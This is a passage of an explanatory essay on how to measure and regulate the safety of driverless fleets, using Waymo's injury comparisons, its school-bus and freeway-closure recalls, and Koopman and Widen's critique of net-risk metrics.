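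In September 2025, Waymo stopped making a second comparison, for crashes with any injury or property damage, because federal reporting rules changed. A crash without injuries that causes $1,000 of damage or less now has to be reported only if it involved a single vehicle or if the company's car struck something, and no data on human drivers follow that rule. Waymo still lists the individual crashes.

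Publishing the files has also led to corrections. Waymo credits two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes in its October 2024 release. In that release, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to its injury total.

### Making gaming harder

A developer can publicly register its endpoints, counting rules, benchmark and thresholds before its fleet starts driving. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that would state these assumptions before anyone uses operating data to compare systems. After one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian, NHTSA similarly required the company to report every 90 days the measures and thresholds by which it judged its safety, including any that would require it to reduce operations. Registration prevents unannounced changes but can't fix a poor endpoint, such as the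 nuScenes score, whose definition users knew in advance.

Auditors need access to raw data, including data from trips on which the company reported nothing. If a company's reports omit 5% of its cars' contacts with other road users, an auditor who draws 60 contacts at random from the sensor logs has a 95% chance of finding at least one omitted contact. The auditor has to draw the sample, and the company must not be able to delete logs before the draw.

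Testing a vehicle on undisclosed scenarios shows whether it can drive safely beyond the scenarios its developer prepared for. If it succeeds in 98 of 100 published scenarios but only 80 of 100 secret ones of similar difficulty, the developer has probably tuned it to the published list. Secret scenarios don't stay secret for long, because the car records everything it encounters and its developer can study the recording. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new ones. They can also add unannounced checks in ordinary traffic, similar to the on-road emissions tests that exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

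Pairing endpoints exposes some kinds of gaming, because gaming one endpoint makes the other worse. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain may crash less often, but it will get stuck more often, and California now requires companies to report both. Each endpoint needs its own threshold, since a combined score would let a very good result on one hide a bad result on the other. Pairing doesn't expose easy miles, because a fleet on empty roads will crash and get stuck less often.

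| Warning sign | Possible cause | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The main outcome changes after results are known | Outcome switching | Register endpoints in advance, and publish the old and new outcomes side by side |
| Written reports leave out what video or other records show | Incomplete reporting | Audit raw data, with a sample that the auditor draws |
| The event rate drops when a definition changes | Different counting | Recalculate earlier results under the new definition |
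| The overall rate falls but the rate on each type of road does not | Easier driving | Publish miles and crashes by road type, hour and weather, and match the benchmark to them |
| The vehicle does much better on published tests than on new ones | Tuning to the test | Use undisclosed scenarios and unannounced road checks |
| A model without sensors scores almost as well as one with them | A test that doesn't require seeing the road | Run a blind model first, and replace the test if it does well |
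| Crashes fall while stranded cars or blocked ambulances increase | Excessive caution | Set thresholds for both endpoints of a pair |

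## Whether endpoints and thresholds can define safe driving

People could still disagree about whether a fleet drives safely even if it met every threshold without gaming the metrics. Meeting the thresholds could be what "safe" means, or only evidence of safety, and the difference matters most when a fleet with an excellent injury rate does something that looks plainly dangerous.

### Operational definitions and construct validity

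An operational definition explains a word by stating how to measure what it names. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a scientific concept is no more than the operations used to measure it. On this view, length is what one finds by laying a ruler end to end. "Safe" could likewise mean "at most one injury crash per million miles on these streets, under these counting rules". Anyone with the data could then check a claim that a vehicle is safe.

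Taken strictly, though, defining safety by how it is measured means that every new way of measuring creates a new concept, and hardly anyone talks about safety like that. Waymo's airbag rate and its injury rate would describe two different kinds of safety, and nobody could sensibly ask which is the better measure. Any safety definition based on reports to the US regulator would also have changed in meaning when the regulator changed its reporting rules in June 2025.

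Psychologists had a similar problem with intelligence and anxiety, which no instrument measures directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers have no true value to compare the test with, so they have to support its validity with several kinds of evidence.

The injury rate agrees well with other measures, since police records, airbag data and insurance claims all put Waymo's rates well below those of human drivers. But it also reflects things other than how well the cars drive, since it falls when more of a fleet's cars run empty. Its weakest point is coverage, because it doesn't count a blocked ambulance or a child whom a car narrowly misses.

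### Words that describe and judge at once

A deeper reason to doubt that measurements can define safe driving is that the word "careful" both describes conduct and evaluates it. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call such words thick concepts, and "cruel" and "brave" are other examples. Calling a driver careful describes their speed and attention, and also judges these good enough for what was at stake. Driving past a school at 20 miles an hour may be careful at three in the morning but careless at three in the afternoon. A definition could keep adding conditions, such as the time of day, parked buses and ice cream vans. But people need a sense of what counts as careful to know which condition to add next, so the list can't replace that sense.

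One answer is that lawmakers can end the list wherever they choose. For example, a British driver who exceeds the speed limit commits an offence, however carefully they drive. But a driver who keeps to the limit can still be guilty of careless driving, because British law also has an open-ended standard. Thresholds for automated vehicles could work the same way. The argument from thick concepts is no reason to drop them, but it does count against treating a pass as settling whether a vehicle drives safely. Britain's draft principles for self-driving vehicles keep evaluative words such as "safely", so they leave the judgement to whoever applies them.

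### Koopman and Widen's case against net risk

The most detailed criticism of a single safety figure is *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), by Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor. They argue that regulators shouldn't rely on net risk, a fleet's total harm compared with that of human drivers. They consider causing less total harm necessary but not sufficient. Only one part of their case depends on mileage. They argued that nobody could measure net risk yet, since robotaxi companies then claimed only one to three million miles each. Waymo has since driven enough miles to largely answer this objection for injuries, but not for deaths.

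An autonomous vehicle can crash less often than the average car even if its computer driver is worse than a human, because its other safety features also prevent crashes. Suppose average cars have 100 crashes over some distance, automatic emergency braking cuts this to 80, and a computer driver then raises it to 90. The fleet has 10% fewer crashes than average cars, but it would have even fewer with human drivers. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. It doesn't seem to explain Waymo's results, which were almost as good when compared with newer human-driven cars.

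Total deaths can also fall while one group's risk rises. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Koopman and Widen want no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups, in which they include road workers, children and people with limited mobility. Testing an immature vehicle in public also transfers risk, since it endangers today's road users to benefit later ones.

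Their third objection is about negligence. A court doesn't acquit someone of killing a pedestrian because they once saved a thousand lives. If a computer driver runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, Koopman and Widen think the law should judge that act as it would a person's, and hold the manufacturer responsible. They also don't want companies to use other people's mistakes as an excuse. In an example based on a real crash, a robotaxi turns across the path of a speeding car because it predicts that the car will turn off, then stops in that car's lane. The speeding driver may bear most of the blame, but a cautious driver would have waited. A fleet should therefore have fewer at-fault crashes, and fewer crashes overall, than human drivers.

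They also want manufacturers to follow the industry's own safety standards, which the United States doesn't require. Checking for this is useful before a fleet has driven many miles, but it can't define safety by itself, because ISO 21448 and UL 4600 let the manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable.

Regulators already consider more than average safety. Recalls in the United States usually concern one dangerous behaviour, whatever the vehicle's overall record. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of cars whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour.

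The remaining criteria are about fairness. One concern is testing in poor districts, where injured residents may receive less compensation. Another is the "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to a failing machine who takes the blame for it. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the test driver had been distracted and that the company's safety culture was seriously deficient. The driver received probation, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

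### Fewer injuries, more injured pedestrians

A hypothetical fleet whose cars avoid other vehicles very well but are slow to detect pedestrians at dusk could shift risk from vehicle occupants to pedestrians.

| People injured per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 300 | 120 |
| Cyclists | 20 | 15 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 350 | 180 |

Total injuries fall by 49%, so the fleet easily passes a threshold based on the total, even though pedestrian injuries rise by half. Someone who both rides and walks may be better off overall, but someone who only walks faces the extra risk with little benefit.

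A separate limit for pedestrians would detect this, but slowly. Suppose the regulator applies the same 5% rule for pausing as in the invented plan for one city, and each crash injures one pedestrian. After 20 million miles, human drivers would have injured six pedestrians on average, so the limit would be 11. The fleet would have injured nine on average, with a 29% chance of reaching the limit. After 100 million miles, the limit would be 40, and the fleet would have about a 79% chance of reaching it.

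Waymo's own figures show no such transfer, since its injury crashes with pedestrians are even further below the human benchmark than its injury crashes overall. But nobody can check for a transfer onto a group that the records don't identify, and Waymo's comparison has no row for road workers or children getting off a bus.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo drove past a school bus with its stop arm extended in Georgia. NHTSA thought there had probably been earlier cases, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Austin's school district soon reported 19 cases in Austin since the start of the school year. In one, according to The Robot Report, a student who had just crossed in front of the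 car was still in the road.

The cause was a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other vehicles' behaviour, the software sometimes treated one of the cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and made it drive on.

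Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and still decided on a recall.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, none of them Waymos, also passed the bus. A fleet could therefore do better than the drivers around it and still break a law that protects children. It would also be easy to blame the assistant,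 and Koopman and Widen warn about that kind of blame.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school bus citation since March.

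### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated them, and began returning them on 25 June.

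Closed-lane incidents happened again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the two that California's Department of Motor Vehicles singled out. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

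The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must show that the cars handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely before they can return, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company also stopped its freeway rides in other states and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It had no lasting fix at the end of November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

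A second recall, filed the same day, did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly obstructed the officer.

### Endpoints that would have caught these failures

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed the freeway problem. Adding freeway miles wouldn't have helped, because there were no injuries to count. The hypothetical staged plan for one city would also have missed the problem, because its freeway stage counted injury crashes and closed lanes weren't among the events that led to an immediate pause.

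| Failure | People most at risk | Endpoint that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Children | Share of stopped school buses that the car passes |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Road workers | Share of closures that the car enters |
| Trying to pass a police traffic break | Officers and other drivers | Share of police instructions that the car disobeys |
| Misreading an officer at an intersection | Anyone crossing | The same, plus any contact |

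All of these are shares of encounters, which can reveal problems that an overall rate of traffic violations would hide. The 12 school bus citations fell within about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove some 14 million miles, so there was less than one per million miles. If the cars met 2,400 stopped school buses in that time (an invented figure), they illegally passed at least one in 200, which would be unacceptable from a school's own drivers.

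A company can also use the share of encounters that end in a violation to test the repair. To show with 95% confidence that a car passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, the company needs about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation, which would take almost nine weeks at the same hypothetical pace.

The freeway cases also violate the assumption in most of these calculations that events happen independently. The 13 entries in spring fell on only three days, because cars with the same software met the same closure. Koopman and Widen warn that such shared faults can invalidate forecasts. The 95% interval for 13 independent events runs from about half the observed rate to 1.7 times it, but with only three independent events it widens to between a fifth of the observed rate and almost three times it.

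### The case for counting injuries

People who judge safety by net risk can reply that neither the school bus violations that led to the recall nor the autumn freeway incidents injured anyone, and that Waymo's cars have had hundreds fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. The company refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

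That refusal is easier to defend than it sounds if only net risk matters. Suppose the pause would have replaced 200,000 Waymo miles in Austin with human driving. By Waymo's figures for the city, that would have meant about 0.55 more injury crashes. A pause that prevented 19 illegal passes would then reduce injuries only if more than one pass in 35 injured a child, which seems unlikely for a car whose sensors still work. But most of the added crashes would be minor, and a car that hits a child may kill the child. If one such collision counts as much as 100 ordinary injury crashes, a weight this calculation can't determine, the pause is worthwhile once more than about one pass in 3,500 injures a child.

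A related reply is that extra criteria delay a technology that saves lives. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 study by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. In the pedestrian example, holding the fleet back for 100 million miles would prevent 15 pedestrian injuries but lead to 185 injuries to other people. A regulator who insists that no group may be worse off has to justify that trade-off.

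The regulator can often take a middle course. If all 15 extra pedestrian injuries happen in a few crowded districts that account for a fifth of the miles, the regulator can keep the fleet out of those districts. Pedestrians are then no worse off, and occupants keep four fifths of their benefit if their injuries are spread evenly across the miles. California did something similar when it closed the freeways to Waymo and left the city streets open.

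Defenders of net risk can also concede the gaps and fill them with more thresholds, all of which the fleet must meet. This answers much of Koopman and Widen's argument well, because an assessor can check by counting whether the fleet meets a limit for each group of road users, one for at-fault crashes and one for serious violations. Their argument is much stronger against a single threshold than against thresholds in general. Accountability for crashes and residents' consent to tests on their streets are harder to express as numbers.

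Each added threshold makes it more likely that a good fleet will fail at least one by chance. If a good fleet has a 10% chance of failing each of ten independent tests through bad luck, it has a 65% chance of failing at least one. To make wrongful refusals less likely, the regulator can require more miles or treat some of the limits as reasons to investigate instead of grounds for refusal.

### Whether more criteria catch up with the value

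Waymo's recalls suggest that the list of criteria will always lag behind the latest failure. A recall in December 2025 concerned school buses. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covered cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Later recalls concerned construction zones in the summer, and closed lanes and police hand signals in November.

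But few of these were surprises. Learner drivers in Texas have to know about school buses, and cones across a lane mean the same thing everywhere. A regulator could have gone through the traffic code before the first driverless trip and written an endpoint for each duty that protects people. So the list of endpoints can converge for duties the law already names. It is much less likely to converge for failures that only a driverless fleet has, such as the mass stranding Koopman and Widen describe, which the company attributed to a phone network overloaded by a concert.

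A missing criterion was only part of the problem. By January 2026 everyone concerned knew that the cars must not pass stopped school buses, and by October that they must stay out of closed lanes. The cars still passed buses and entered closed lanes, so the weak point was the evidence that each repair worked. The criteria also affect one another. An endpoint for blocked buses would have favoured the feature that sent cars past stop arms, and a developer who adds a rule after each incident may cause another incident by doing so.

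Broader rules can address failures that nobody has specified in advance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes 2026 regulations that let officials close an area to automated vehicles during an emergency. The rule works for a fire, a flood or something nobody has thought of, because a person decides at the time. The power to act on an "imminent hazard" is similarly open-ended. California used it against a fleet with an excellent injury record, without waiting for a defined endpoint for closed lanes. However, a company can't know in advance exactly what will trigger this power, and an official could use it badly.

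### Who may set the trade-offs

The Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stop driving at those hours. NHTSA took up the request and emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo made the decision, although it earned the fares and other people's children bore the risk. Koopman and Widen list as an open question whether higher levels of government should be able to stop towns from setting their own limits, for example near schools.

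A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, should decide how many minor injuries are as bad as the death of one child, and whether pedestrians may bear more risk so that passengers bear less. Waymo probably knows better than anyone how likely its cars are to hit a child while passing a bus, but that knowledge gives it no special authority on these questions.

Public opinion can't settle them alone either. A study cited by Koopman and Widen found that people might tolerate automated vehicles that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Road workers are a small minority in any such survey, and the majority could choose to save time at the workers' expense. This is a good reason to treat the rule against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups as a constraint that officials may relax only if they say so openly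 and hear from the people affected. In urgent cases, a school district or fire department could be allowed to suspend driverless service in a small area for a few days, until the regulator decides.
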